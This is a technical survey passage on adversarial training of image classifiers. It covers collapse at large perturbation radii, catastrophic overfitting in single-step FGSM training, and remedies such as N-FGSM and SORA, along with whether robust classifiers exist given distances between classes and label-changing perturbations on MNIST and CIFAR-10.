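Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at L∞ radii of 0, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. The small early gradients and large late gradients described in the previous section come from these runs, and LeNet networks on MNIST behaved the same way. Both changes fit the theory, since the linear case suggests a weak pull away from the starting weights and scattering would keep gradients from vanishing.

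They also measured how sharply the loss curves around the final weights, using the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The top 20 eigenvalues all grew with the radius. A larger radius could increase the eigenvalues by scaling up the whole loss, so they compared the average loss at randomly drawn weights. The average was 2.3034 at radius 0 and 2.3071 at 8/255, far too small a difference to explain the change in curvature.

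Logistic regression offers a plausible reason for the sharper minima. If the weight vector has norm 1 and an example has margin m (its distance on the correct side of the boundary, in the norm that matches the attack), the example contributes to the curvature in proportion to

$$\frac{e^{m-\varepsilon}}{(1+e^{m-\varepsilon})^2}$$

With m = 3 this is 0.045 for a clean example and 0.197 at a radius of 2. The attack moves the example from the flat part of the loss towards the decision boundary, where the curvature is highest. Liu and colleagues prove that curvature grows with the radius in every direction as long as a linear classifier can still classify all the attacked examples correctly. *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression* (2021) proves a similar result for L2 attacks.

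Liu and colleagues ran the most direct test of the proposed mechanism. They moved a trained network's weights a short distance in two opposite directions, attacked the training images at both points, and compared the perturbations. Along a random direction, the perturbations stayed very similar and the robust error did not change. Along the direction where the loss curves most, the perturbations became much less alike and the robust error rose sharply. Because the test compares points a finite distance apart, it cannot distinguish a true jump in the perturbations from a fast but continuous change.

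In a further experiment, they trained pairs of networks from different starting weights and searched for a curved path of low loss between each pair. At small radii they easily found one. At larger radii the loss rose along the paths they found, which suggests that good solutions lie in more isolated regions.

The CIFAR-10 runs stop at 8/255, a radius where training works, so applying the explanation to failures at 16/255 or 32/255 is an extrapolation. The Hessian also does not capture the jumps. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, note that sharpness studies, including the one by Liu and colleagues, compute the Hessian with the attacked images held fixed, which leaves out the effect that $2\varepsilon L_{\theta x}$ describes.

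Feng and Paudice also found a different pattern when they trained four types of network on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent, which computes each update from all training images at once. Gradient descent with step size η is sure to lower a smooth loss only while the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian, stays below 2/η. In clean training, the sharpness typically rose to about that level and stayed there. In adversarial training, it rose at first and then drifted downwards. When they replaced the attacks with small random perturbations, the sharpness again behaved much as it did in clean training, so changing the images at every step is not enough to cause the decline.

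This appears to contradict the finding that adversarial training ends in sharper minima, but several differences in set-up could explain the disagreement. Feng and Paudice used a squared-error loss and a constant step size, whereas Liu and colleagues used cross-entropy, small batches and a falling learning rate. With cross-entropy, a network that is almost certain of every clean training image sits on a very flat part of the loss, so the network Liu and colleagues trained on clean images may have been in an unusually flat region. Neither study is enough to conclude that adversarial training always raises or always lowers curvature.

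### Dead layers and network size

Narrow networks can fail more drastically. A ReLU unit is dead if it outputs zero for every training image. Adversarial training tends to favour dead units because no perturbation can change their output. If a whole layer is dead, it blocks the gradient and passes on the same values for every image, so the network always gives the same answer. A narrow layer has fewer units to lose, and Liu and colleagues report that this failure usually happens in narrow networks at large radii.

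Their standard MNIST network, which has 32 and 64 channels in its two convolutional layers and a hidden layer of 1,024 units, trains at a constant radius of 0.4. Versions a quarter and an eighth as wide, with 256 and 128 hidden units, did not converge at that radius. But the same networks gave competitive results when the radius grew gradually during training. So robust weights exist even for the small networks, but training at a constant radius does not find them.

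Mądry and colleagues had already concluded that a network needs far more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify clean images. They reasoned that the decision boundary can be much more complicated when it must keep every perturbed version of an image on the correct side than when it only has to separate the original images. A wider network helps with this limit on what the network can represent, and also with dead layers, which limit what training can find.

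Comparing widths alone therefore doesn't show which problem a wider network has solved. The results on narrow MNIST networks do, because gradual training made those networks learn without adding any units. Extra width isn't always enough, either. Shaeiri and colleagues replaced the small MNIST network with ResNet-18 at a radius of 0.4, and it did not help.

### The line from the starting weights to the final ones

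Shaeiri and colleagues looked at the same problem by plotting the adversarial loss along a straight line in weight space. With $\theta_0$ as the random starting weights and $\theta_1$ as the weights at the end of training, they computed the loss at

$$\theta=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1,\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1$$

for 200 values of α, using a batch of 512 MNIST images. They compared clean training with training at radii of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. For small radii the loss along the line was convex, like a cross-section of a bowl. As the radius grew, it stopped being convex. When they started instead from a network already trained at 0.3, the line to the new weights was again close to convex.

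They conclude that gradient descent may not easily reach good weights from a random start at a large radius. The plots fit this account but do not establish it. Each plot shows a single line through a high-dimensional space, and training need not follow that line. The line also ends wherever training stopped, which at a large radius may not be a good network. A different starting point made training at 0.4 possible with the same network and loss, which is stronger evidence. It shows that at least some of the failures at that radius happen because training doesn't find a robust classifier, not because none exists.

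Xing and colleagues study how adversarial training departs from clean training as attacks get stronger. Comparing whole training paths is difficult for deep networks, so they compare losses instead. They define the critical radius as the largest radius at which adversarial training still brings its training loss down to the loss of a cleanly trained network on clean test images. Below this radius, the attack adds less to the loss than the ordinary gap between training and test images does. On CIFAR-10, the clean test loss was 0.1837 and adversarial training at 0.5/255 reached a training loss of 0.1802, so the critical radius is about 0.5/255.

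| Data set | Critical L∞ radius | Customary radius | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5/255 | 8/255 | 16 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.0/255 | 8/255 | 8 |
| SVHN | 4.9/255 | 8/255 | 1.6 |
| MNIST | 48/255 | 76.5/255 (0.3) | 1.6 |

The commonly used radii are all larger than the critical radii. Theory that treats an attack as a small disturbance of clean training therefore does not apply to them, least of all on CIFAR-10.

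The critical radius is still a poor predictor of collapse. Training on CIFAR-10 works at 16 times the critical radius, while the MNIST network that Sharma and Chen tested collapsed at 0.4, only about twice the critical radius in the table, though that value was estimated on a different network. The critical radius also falls as the training set grows. It was higher with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images (3.3/255) than with 50,000, yet nobody would expect less data to make a network more robust. Xing and colleagues present the critical radius as a diagnostic, not as a rule for choosing a radius.

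Network width has a mixed effect on the critical radius. On MNIST, increasing the first fully connected layer from 16 to 128 units raised the radius from 26.1/255 to 48/255. On CIFAR-10, making a 34-layer network ten times as wide left the radius at 1.1/255.

### When training does converge

Some results seem to contradict the idea that large radii prevent learning. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) studies classes whose inputs are normally distributed. In one experiment, the inputs had 100 coordinates, each with a class mean of size 1 and a variance of 1, and the radius was larger than 1. The attacker could therefore move a typical example past the midpoint between the classes in every coordinate, making it look mislabelled. Linear classifiers trained on such examples could still reach perfect test accuracy.

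That accuracy has to be on clean inputs, because no linear classifier could resist the attack on most examples at this radius. It is compatible with the proof that zero weights are optimal, because clean accuracy depends only on the direction of the weights, not their size, and gradient descent with a constant step size does not settle at zero. In the one-weight example at a radius of 1.2, θ jumps to the negative side in one step and takes about eleven to return. It has the correct sign about eleven-twelfths of the time, although its worst-case loss is never below ln 2. A similar effect may keep the Gaussian classifiers' weights pointing in the right direction. A model can therefore stay accurate on clean inputs at a radius where adversarial training cannot make it usefully robust.

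Other work proves that adversarial training converges in overparametrised networks, which have far more weights than they need to fit the data. Shaeiri and colleagues cite a 2019 proof by Gao and colleagues as showing convergence at any radius in a simple setting, while Xing and colleagues cite it as requiring sufficiently weak attacks. They may be referring to different parts of the claim. Training can converge to the lowest worst-case loss that a family of networks allows even if that loss is high, and at a large radius a constant classifier may be what achieves it. A convergence guarantee is therefore useful for robustness only if there is also reason to think that a robust network exists.

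Feng and Paudice explicitly assume this second condition. Their analysis of L∞ attacks on linear two-class models requires that some linear classifier get every training example right under every permitted perturbation. This excludes the case in which zero weights are optimal. They also use full-batch gradient descent and can compute the worst-case loss exactly, so neither random batches nor weak attacks can affect training.

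Under these conditions, for any constant step size, the direction of the weights always converges to the one with the largest robust margin, but very slowly. After t steps the remaining error is at most of order ln ln t / ln t, which falls only from 0.28 at a thousand steps to 0.19 at a million. There is a two-example data set on which the error shrinks at this rate.

For adversarial training with any L∞ radius c between 0 and 2, and any sufficiently large number of steps T, Feng and Paudice construct a data set on which the loss after T steps is still above a positive constant that depends only on c. This holds for every constant step size. If training continues indefinitely, the loss also rises infinitely often. In clean training on separable data, by contrast, the loss may go up and down early on but eventually falls at every step.

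The data set contains a single example. One of its input values is 2, and the others are all equal and tiny, well below the radius. The attacker can reverse the sign of the tiny values, so the best weights for them are zero. But the L1 term in the worst-case loss has a kink at zero, and gradient descent keeps stepping over it. Each of these weights reduces the margin only slightly, but with a large step size their combined effect is more than eight times the gain from the one useful input.

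This proves that gradient scattering can occur even when a robust classifier exists and the attack is exact. However, for 100 steps at a radius of 1, the construction needs an input with 1.6 billion tiny values, compared with 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. The theorem therefore rules out a single guarantee on training speed for all separable data sets, but it doesn't predict slow training on any particular image collection.

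## Sudden loss of robustness in single-step training

Catastrophic overfitting is the sudden loss of robustness to PGD during single-step training, often within a single epoch. FGSM relies on the loss being nearly linear, whereas a multi-step attack can change direction when the loss is curved.

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) defines catastrophic overfitting by criteria that can be checked against a training log. Accuracy against ten-step PGD (PGD-10) on held-out images must drop by more than 30 points in one epoch and stay below 10% for the next three, while accuracy against FGSM stays above 30%. The FGSM condition excludes constant classifiers.

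### How the collapse looks

Pan trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255 and saved the weights every 100 batches. Robustness collapsed between epochs 19 and 21 in all three runs. Between two consecutive saves, PGD-10 accuracy fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Over the same 100 batches, the cosine similarity between the directions of the training attack and the PGD attack fell from 0.82 to zero. The training attack had become harmless, so the network was in effect training on clean images, which probably explains the gain in clean accuracy.

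A weak multi-step attack can also fail to reveal the collapse. The network's accuracy against PGD with three steps of 2/255 rose to 86%, while its accuracy against PGD-10 collapsed. Three such steps can move an input by at most 6/255, which is less than the radius, so detecting the collapse requires an attack with more steps.

Clean accuracy remains high on some datasets but not on others. The FGSM-trained networks in *SORA* kept a clean accuracy of 83.80% on CIFAR-10, but only 36.54% on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images in nine classes, and 15.98% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The PathMNIST network was not a constant classifier, since it labelled 80.81% of FGSM-attacked images correctly, more than twice its score on clean ones. A ResNet-18 trained with TRADES on the same data scored the same 18.64% on clean images and against every attack, as a constant classifier would.

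### Why one step stops finding the worst point

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, p its sign and H the matrix of second derivatives. Along the FGSM direction, the loss is approximately

$$L(x+\alpha p)\approx L(x)+\alpha\,\|g\|_1+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,p^\top H p$$

If the loss is linear, the last term is zero and the full step α = ε reaches the worst point in the L∞ ball. If the loss curves downwards along p, it peaks at

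$$\alpha^*=\frac{\|g\|_1}{|p^\top H p|}$$

and at twice that distance it is back to its value on the clean image. Doubling the radius doubles the linear term but quadruples the curvature term, so a larger radius puts more strain on the linear assumption.

Suppose the loss along the attack direction peaks at 3/255. A step of 4/255 still gets 89% of the largest possible increase, but a step of 8/255 lands where the loss is lower than on the clean image. Training on that second point does nothing to lower the peak, and the network can reduce its training loss further by making the loss curve more sharply.

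*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* uses the term "abnormal adversarial examples" for inputs like these, where the attack lowers the loss, and finds a few of them before the collapse. They give poor warning of the collapse, though, since in the training logs of *SORA* their number started to rise only after the accuracies against FGSM and PGD had diverged.

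The bend is clear when the one-step attack uses different radii. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of two CIFAR-10 networks trained at radius 8/255, one with FGSM and one with PGD-10.

| Attack radius | FGSM-trained, against FGSM | FGSM-trained, against PGD | PGD-trained, against FGSM | PGD-trained, against PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 38.17 | 0.19 | 70.87 | 70.50 |
| 5/255 | 91.33 | 0.04 | 64.14 | 63.10 |
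| 9/255 | 58.07 | 0.04 | 50.86 | 45.94 |
| 13/255 | 49.33 | 0.07 | 40.66 | 30.32 |
| 17/255 | 41.18 | 0.04 | 31.47 | 16.96 |

The PGD-trained network's accuracy falls steadily as the attack grows, but the FGSM-trained network does far worse against a step of 3/255 than against one of 5/255. *SORA* calls this epsilon overfitting, meaning that the network has learned to classify correctly where a fixed step lands, but not at the points between there and the original input.

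The region where a network is close to linear can be very small. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, developed a training method for MNIST that assumes the network acts as a linear map plus a constant around each image. The method matched 40-step PGD training for perturbations up to 1.2% of the image's L2 norm and three-step training up to 2%, but fell behind each at larger perturbations.

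Pan's measurements help explain why training does not restore the lost robustness. Pan kept a moving average of the weights, whose PGD-10 accuracy stayed at 44% to 46% throughout the collapse. Moving in a straight line from the average to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the robustness, so reducing the training loss does little to move the weights back. The measurements do not explain why the weights leave the robust region. Pan argues informally that random noise makes them drift out, but excludes plain FGSM training from this argument because the drift there has a consistent direction.

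*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which a network learns to respond to a planted trigger. In this case the trigger would be the training perturbation. FGSM uses the true label to compute its gradient, so the perturbation can contain information about that label. This would explain how the PathMNIST network could classify attacked images better than clean ones. The backdoor account is compatible with the curvature account, which describes the shape of the loss but not what the network has learned to recognise.

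### Random starts, gradient alignment and stronger noise

Wong, Rice and Kolter proposed the first widely used fix in *Fast is better than free*. Their method, FGSM-RS, adds uniform noise between −ε and ε to each pixel value, takes one gradient step and clips the result to the ε-ball. For a radius of 8/255, they recommended a step size of 10/255.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) addressed the curvature directly. They added a penalty to the FGSM-RS training loss for any difference in direction between the gradient at the clean image and the gradient at a random point nearby:

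$$\Omega=1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(x,y),\;\nabla_x L(x+\eta,y)\big),\qquad \eta\sim \mathcal{U}(-\varepsilon,\varepsilon)^d$$

If the loss is linear, the two gradients are identical and the penalty is zero. This method, called gradient alignment or GradAlign, loses most of the time that single-step training saves. In *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026), it took 5,612 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with 6,954 for PGD training and about 1,900 for FGSM-RS.

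De Jorge and colleagues (2022) returned to random noise with N-FGSM, which draws larger noise, from −2ε to 2ε, takes a step of ε and skips the clipping, so it can change a pixel value by up to 3ε. At 8/255, some training images therefore lie well outside the perturbation set. N-FGSM makes perturbations longer and works better, so the benefit of random starts cannot come only from the shorter perturbations that remain after clipping, which was Andriushchenko and Flammarion's explanation. *SORA* instead attributes the benefit to variety in where the attack lands, which prevents the network from shaping its loss around one fixed point.

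Whether a method breaks down depends as much on the network and the data as on the radius, as these reruns from *SORA* show. All of them use a radius of 8/255, and the figures are mean accuracies in percent against AutoAttack.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28 | CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28 | PathMNIST, PreActResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
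| FGSM-RS | 42.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.03 |
| GradAlign | 42.49 | 43.63 | 7.74 | 0.77 |
| N-FGSM | 43.95 | 45.26 | 23.74 | 1.90 |
| SORA | 43.83 | 44.96 | 23.77 | 35.54 |
| PGD-10 | 46.15 | 47.17 | 25.20 | 50.70 |

FGSM-RS stays robust at 8/255 on the smaller CIFAR-10 network but not on the wider one. GradAlign stays robust on both, but its CIFAR-100 results vary widely between runs. N-FGSM fails only on PathMNIST, where halving its step size raised PGD-10 accuracy from 18.84% to 37.08%. The same change lowered PGD-10 accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.73% to 39.84%.

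### SORA and other recent methods

SORA, the method that gives the paper its name, adjusts the attack step to the curvature. It compares the slope of the loss along p at the attacked image with the slope at the starting point. With g′ as the gradient at the attacked image and v as a running average of $p^\top g'/\|g\|_1$, the largest step for the next batch is

$$\alpha^*=\min\Big(2\varepsilon,\;\frac{0.02}{1-v}\Big)$$

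or simply 2ε if v is 1 or more. If the loss is linear, the slope stays the same and v is 1. If the slope falls off quickly, v is small and the step shrinks. Each pixel value then gets its own random step between zero and α*, on top of a random start. Like N-FGSM, SORA does not clip the result to the ball. Ordinary training already computes both gradients, so the adjustment costs almost nothing. The angle between them also serves as an alarm: in one FGSM run it started to widen about 50 batches before the accuracies against FGSM and PGD visibly separated.

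On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, SORA used the maximum step in all but a few early batches, so adapting the step had very little effect. This may be why SORA and N-FGSM score almost the same there. On PathMNIST, the step changed constantly and SORA scored much higher than N-FGSM. That comparison favours SORA somewhat, because its developers used PathMNIST to set two of its three parameters, while the main results for the other methods use settings recommended for other data.

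Pan's remedy resets the network to the moving average of its weights whenever PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images, measured after each epoch, falls more than eight points below its best value so far. Pan combined this with a single-step method that penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs without the reset collapsed, to about 7.5% accuracy against AutoAttack. None of the runs with the reset collapsed, and their mean accuracy was 50.45%. PGD training with averaged weights reached 50.49% but took about twice as long.

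The reset has to come early. In one run, raising the threshold from eight points to ten delayed the reset by an epoch, and the network finished at 7.94%. Resetting also cannot fix plain FGSM training, because the moving average eventually degrades as well. Pan notes that four runs without a collapse are still compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

A published score may show no sign that robustness collapsed during training. Pan and Yao compare more than twenty fast methods at 8/255, averaging the weights and keeping the version of each network with the best held-out PGD-10 accuracy. With this procedure, plain FGSM scores 37.28% against AutoAttack, compared with 0.00% in the reruns above. The procedure fairly measures the best network a method can produce, but it does not show whether training was stable.

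### Training at 12/255 and 16/255

*SORA* also compares four single-step methods on CIFAR-10 at larger radii: N-FGSM, SORA, ATAS and MultiGrad. ATAS takes smaller steps on images with large gradients. MultiGrad computes gradients from three random starts and changes only the pixel values where all three have the same sign. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then PGD-10 accuracy, in percent.

| Method | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
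|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAS | 90.63 / 61.53 | 87.25 / 41.91 | 86.89 / 12.08 | 83.89 / 8.86 |
| MultiGrad | 87.56 / 66.49 | 80.62 / 48.22 | 73.50 / 36.65 | 74.87 / 0.00 |
| N-FGSM | 87.40 / 66.44 | 79.05 / 48.73 | 69.36 / 37.54 | 61.20 / 29.23 |
| SORA | 87.85 / 66.86 | 79.90 / 48.64 | 72.18 / 37.32 | 67.66 / 27.12 |

(The original comparison lists 43.33% for MultiGrad at 8/255. That is its AutoAttack score elsewhere in the paper, where its PGD-10 accuracy is 48.22%, so the table here uses the second figure.)

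MultiGrad keeps up with the others until 12/255 but has no robustness left at 16/255. ATAS already does badly at 12/255, and its results vary widely between runs, which suggests that only some runs collapsed. N-FGSM and SORA show no sign of collapse at any of the four radii.

The comparison omits the network and the number of epochs. Its 8/255 results match those for PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18, so the other columns probably use that network too. The comparison also includes no attack stronger than PGD-10. At 8/255, AutoAttack lowers N-FGSM's accuracy from 48.73% to 43.95% and SORA's from 48.64% to 43.83%, so it would probably lower their scores at 16/255 as well.

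The 29.23% for N-FGSM and 27.12% for SORA are upper limits, and a stronger attack could lower both substantially and change their order. NuAT, another single-step method, scored 29.37% against PGD-10 at 8/255 on a WideResNet-28 but only 7.13% against AutoAttack. PGD-10 may also be a weaker test at 16/255. The paper's PGD-10 training attack uses steps of 2/255, and if the test attack does the same, it can move a pixel value by at most 20/255 in a set that is 32/255 wide. MultiGrad already scores zero, so a stronger attack would not change its result.

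Methods that avoid the collapse still lose clean accuracy as the radius grows. Between 8/255 and 16/255, clean accuracy drops by 18 points with N-FGSM and by 12 with SORA. The networks that Addepalli and colleagues trained with PGD lost 16 points over the same range, even though PGD is a multi-step attack. At 16/255, the two methods with the best clean accuracy are ATAS and MultiGrad, which have little or no robustness. SORA has about six points more clean accuracy than N-FGSM and two points less robust accuracy. If the PGD-10 figures are accurate, SORA makes fewer errors overall than N-FGSM unless attackers alter more than about three quarters of the inputs.

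## When a perturbation changes the true class

At some radii, adversarial training may fail because no classifier can be both accurate and robust. The network is trained to give every input in the ball around an example the same label as that example. If the ball is large enough, it also contains inputs whose true class is different, and the network has to misclassify them to meet this objective. If this argument is right, better optimisation would not help.

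If two images in the data set have different labels and the balls around them overlap, no network can reach perfect robust accuracy. But a ball may instead contain an altered image that a person would put in another class, though the data set has nothing like it. A network can then still reach perfect robust accuracy, but only by mislabelling the altered image.

### Two points and two Gaussians

Shaeiri and colleagues illustrate the impossible case with a data set of two inputs, $x_1$ with label 1 and $x_2$ with label −1, which occur equally often. If the distance between them is at most ε, the attacker can turn either one into the other. A classifier that outputs 1 everywhere in the ε-ball around $x_1$ then also outputs 1 at $x_2$. Its robust accuracy is 50%, the same as a constant classifier's.

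The conflict starts at half that radius. Once the distance is 2ε or less, the midpoint lies in both balls, and a classifier can give it only one label. But while the distance is greater than ε, a classifier can still be right on both clean inputs and robust at one of them by outputting 1 inside the ball around $x_1$ and −1 everywhere else.

Real classes are spread out, so Shaeiri and colleagues also study two equally common classes with normally distributed inputs. The class means are $\mu_1$ and $\mu_{-1}$, and the standard deviation is σ in every direction. Against L2 attacks of radius ε, the lowest possible robust error is

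$$\Phi\left(\frac{-\|\mu_1-\mu_{-1}\|_2+2\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below t. The best boundary runs halfway between the means, and the attacker pushes each input straight towards it. With means 4 apart and a variance of 1, each mean is 2 away from the boundary, and an attack of radius 1 halves that distance.

| L2 radius | Lowest robust error |
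|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 15.9% |
| 2 | 50% |

In this example, every increase in the radius makes the task harder, so there is no sharp cutoff between feasible and infeasible radii. The boundary stays in the same place, so the clean error is 2.3% at every radius. At a radius of 3, the formula gives a robust error of 84%. A constant classifier does better, with an error of 50%, but the theorem doesn't cover it because it has no boundary.

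### A radius of 0.5 on MNIST

At an L∞ radius of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same plain grey square, because every pixel value between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of middle grey. A classifier gives that square one label, so it can be robust only on images of one class. At this radius or above, no network can have higher robust accuracy than the best constant classifier, which gets 11.35% on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10.

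The networks that Sharma and Chen trained on MNIST collapsed to constant classifiers at radii of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. No network could have done better at 0.5 or 0.6. The collapse at 0.4 was a training failure, since Shaeiri and colleagues reached about 90% at that radius by starting from weights already trained at 0.3.

Shaeiri and colleagues also prove that the limit can appear suddenly. In their model of black-and-white images, each pixel is either 0 or 1, and the class determines which value is more likely. At any L∞ radius below 0.5, rounding every pixel to the nearer value undoes the attack, so the lowest robust error equals the lowest clean error. At 0.5, the lowest robust error jumps to 50%, the same as guessing between the two classes. MNIST digits are mostly black and white, which may be why networks can learn at much larger radii there than on colour photographs.

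Yet Shaeiri and colleagues also trained a network at 0.5, again starting from weights trained at 0.3. It seemed to be 80% robust when they tested it with the PGD attack used in training. Its accuracy fell to 30% when they lengthened the attack to 1,000 smaller steps of 0.01, and to between 14% and 20% when they ran 2,000 steps that followed the gradient itself instead of only its sign. Neither of these stronger attacks noticeably changed the accuracy of the network trained at 0.4.

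This is gradient masking, because the permitted set contained a grey square that the network mislabels for at least 88.65% of the test images, but the gradients did not lead the attack to it or to any other adversarial image. Even the strongest of these attacks missed some, since 14% is still above the limit of 11.35%. Replacing every image with the grey square would have been more effective and requires no gradients. A likely reason is that, in plots of the loss around test images, the loss jumps suddenly for the network trained at 0.5 but not for the one trained at 0.4.

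Training with a finer attack (200 steps of size 0.005) removed some of the false robustness. The final training loss rose from 0.6 to 1.2, and test accuracy against that attack fell from 80% to 30%. Shaeiri and colleagues compare this to the way FGSM-trained networks overfit to a single-step attack. They suspect that training at 0.5 would become impossible if the attack solved the inner problem accurately enough. They are right in the sense that every image can be changed into the same grey square at this radius, so no classifier could do better than a constant one against such an attack.

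### Measured distances between classes

Adversarial training has trouble on colour images at radii much smaller than 0.5, and the main objection to the infeasibility argument applies at these smaller radii. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured the L∞ distance from every training image, and from every test image, to the nearest training image with a different label. The last column below is half the smallest distance between two training images with different labels, which is the radius at which the balls around them first touch.

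| Data set | Radius they attacked with | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | First contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.369 (94/255) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 (27/255) |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 (12/255) |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 (23/255) |

The distances between classes are all more than twice the attack radius, so balls around images from different classes do not overlap. Yang and colleagues prove that a perfectly robust and accurate classifier therefore exists. This classifier picks the class whose nearest member is closest to the input. Suppose the classes are at least 2r apart and an attacker moves an image by less than r. The original image is still less than r away, while every member of another class is more than r away, so the classifier's answer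 does not change. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness at the usual radii comes from current training methods and is not inherent in the data.

The table needs some corrections, but they do not change this conclusion. The SVHN distance excludes three of the 73,257 training images, of which two are copies of the same image with different labels and the third is very noisy. Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of the ImageNet classes, also contains three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy images. Yang and colleagues summarise the distances as three to seven times the typical radius, but the ratio for Restricted ImageNet is 36, because they chose a radius less than a third of the usual 4/255. For MNIST they used the smaller of the two usual radii. At the larger one, 0.3, the smallest distance is only about 2.5 times the radius, but the balls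 still do not overlap.

On CIFAR-10 the closest pair of balls touches at a radius of 27/255, so overlap cannot explain why several methods do so badly at 16/255. At 32/255 some balls do overlap, which rules out a perfect score on the training set. But the 27/255 figure comes from a single pair of images, so it does not show how many other pairs overlap. On MNIST the closest balls overlap at 0.4, where Shaeiri and colleagues still reached about 90% robust accuracy. So overlap at 32/255 does not by itself explain robust accuracies close to chance.

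Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem covers every image a class can contain, while their measurements cover only a sample. A larger sample could shorten the smallest distance between classes but not lengthen it. Constructing the classifier in the proof also requires every possible member of each class, which no training set provides.

In their training runs on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, an adversarially trained network classified about 93% of attacked training images correctly but only 43.5% of attacked test images. Adding dropout, which switches off random units during training, raised a TRADES-trained network's accuracy on attacked test images from 48.6% to 52.3%.

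*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) argues that a network may be unable to learn robustness from the same data that lets it generalise well, even though human vision shows that robust and accurate classification is possible. The paper constructs a family of problems in which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and a simple linear rule learns to classify clean inputs perfectly, but that accuracy does not guarantee robustness.

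Theoretical work still often assumes that classes are well separated. Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, cite the measurements by Yang and colleagues to justify assuming a radius much smaller than the distance between classes. Their proof that adversarial training makes a two-layer network rely on more robust features therefore applies only to small radii.

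### Digits that people read differently

Distances within a data set cover only the images it contains. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked directly for altered images outside the data set. They define the true class of an image as the label people give it. Unlike an ordinary adversarial example, an invariance-based one changes the true class but leaves the network's prediction the same. Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the true class of x. A network that is robust on x at any radius above ε*(x) must have invariance-based adversarial examples.

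To find perturbations that change the true class on MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues took a test digit and searched the training set for the most similar image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts. They used that image to alter the test digit within a fixed L∞ radius, and made 100 altered images this way at each radius. One author also altered 50 digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the radius. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and original digits. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

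| L∞ radius | Automated attack | Made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Everyone gave the same label to 98 of the 100 original digits. The success rates are lower bounds on how many digits have a label-changing perturbation, since a failed attempt does not show that none exists. At a radius of 0.4, the rate rose from 37% with the automated search to 88%, so the automated search missed many of these digits.

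These results are a partial answer to Yang and colleagues. At radius 0.3, the balls around MNIST training images do not touch, so a classifier can give every point in each ball the label of the image at its center. But for at least a fifth of the digits, people would disagree with that classifier about at least one altered version. The smallest distance between images in the data set therefore greatly overstates how far an image is from the nearest one that people would label differently.

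A formal proof of robustness does not solve this problem. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at a radius of 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered digits, it gave the original label 96% of the time, as expected from its certificate, but agreed with the human labels only 63% of the time. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with the human labels 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it assumes that the original label is right everywhere within the radius.

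An ordinary network did better on these images than the robust networks did. Among digits that people labelled differently after a perturbation of radius 0.3, an undefended ResNet-18 agreed with the new label 33% of the time, and a network trained with PGD at 0.3 never did. Each figure comes from at most a few dozen images, so both are rough. But Tramèr and colleagues saw the same trend when they trained networks at radii from 0 to 0.4. Networks trained at larger radii agreed with people less often, and even radii below 0.1 had some effect.

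### Why a network can learn the wrong invariance

A network can be trained on MNIST at a radius of 0.4, even though so many perturbations of that size change the true class, because MNIST contains only tidy, centred digits. The label-changing images are missing from the data, so no training example contradicts the requirement that the network keep the original label.

Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with a small example. The true class z is either +1 or −1. One feature equals z/2 and determines what people see. A second feature nearly always equals z in the data set, because the people who collected the data left out unusual cases, but it is almost unrelated to the class in the wider world. An L∞ perturbation slightly larger than 0.5 can reverse the sign of the first feature and so change the true class. A network that ignores the first feature and uses only the second withstands perturbations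 of up to 0.99 and scores almost perfectly on the data set.

MNIST seems to have features like this. One candidate that Tramèr and colleagues mention is the number of pixels brighter than 0.5, which helps to predict the digit 8 and is robust to perturbations of 0.4. The rounding rule in the model of black-and-white images has the same weakness, because it recovers the original digit after any attack smaller than 0.5, even when a person would read the altered image as a different digit.

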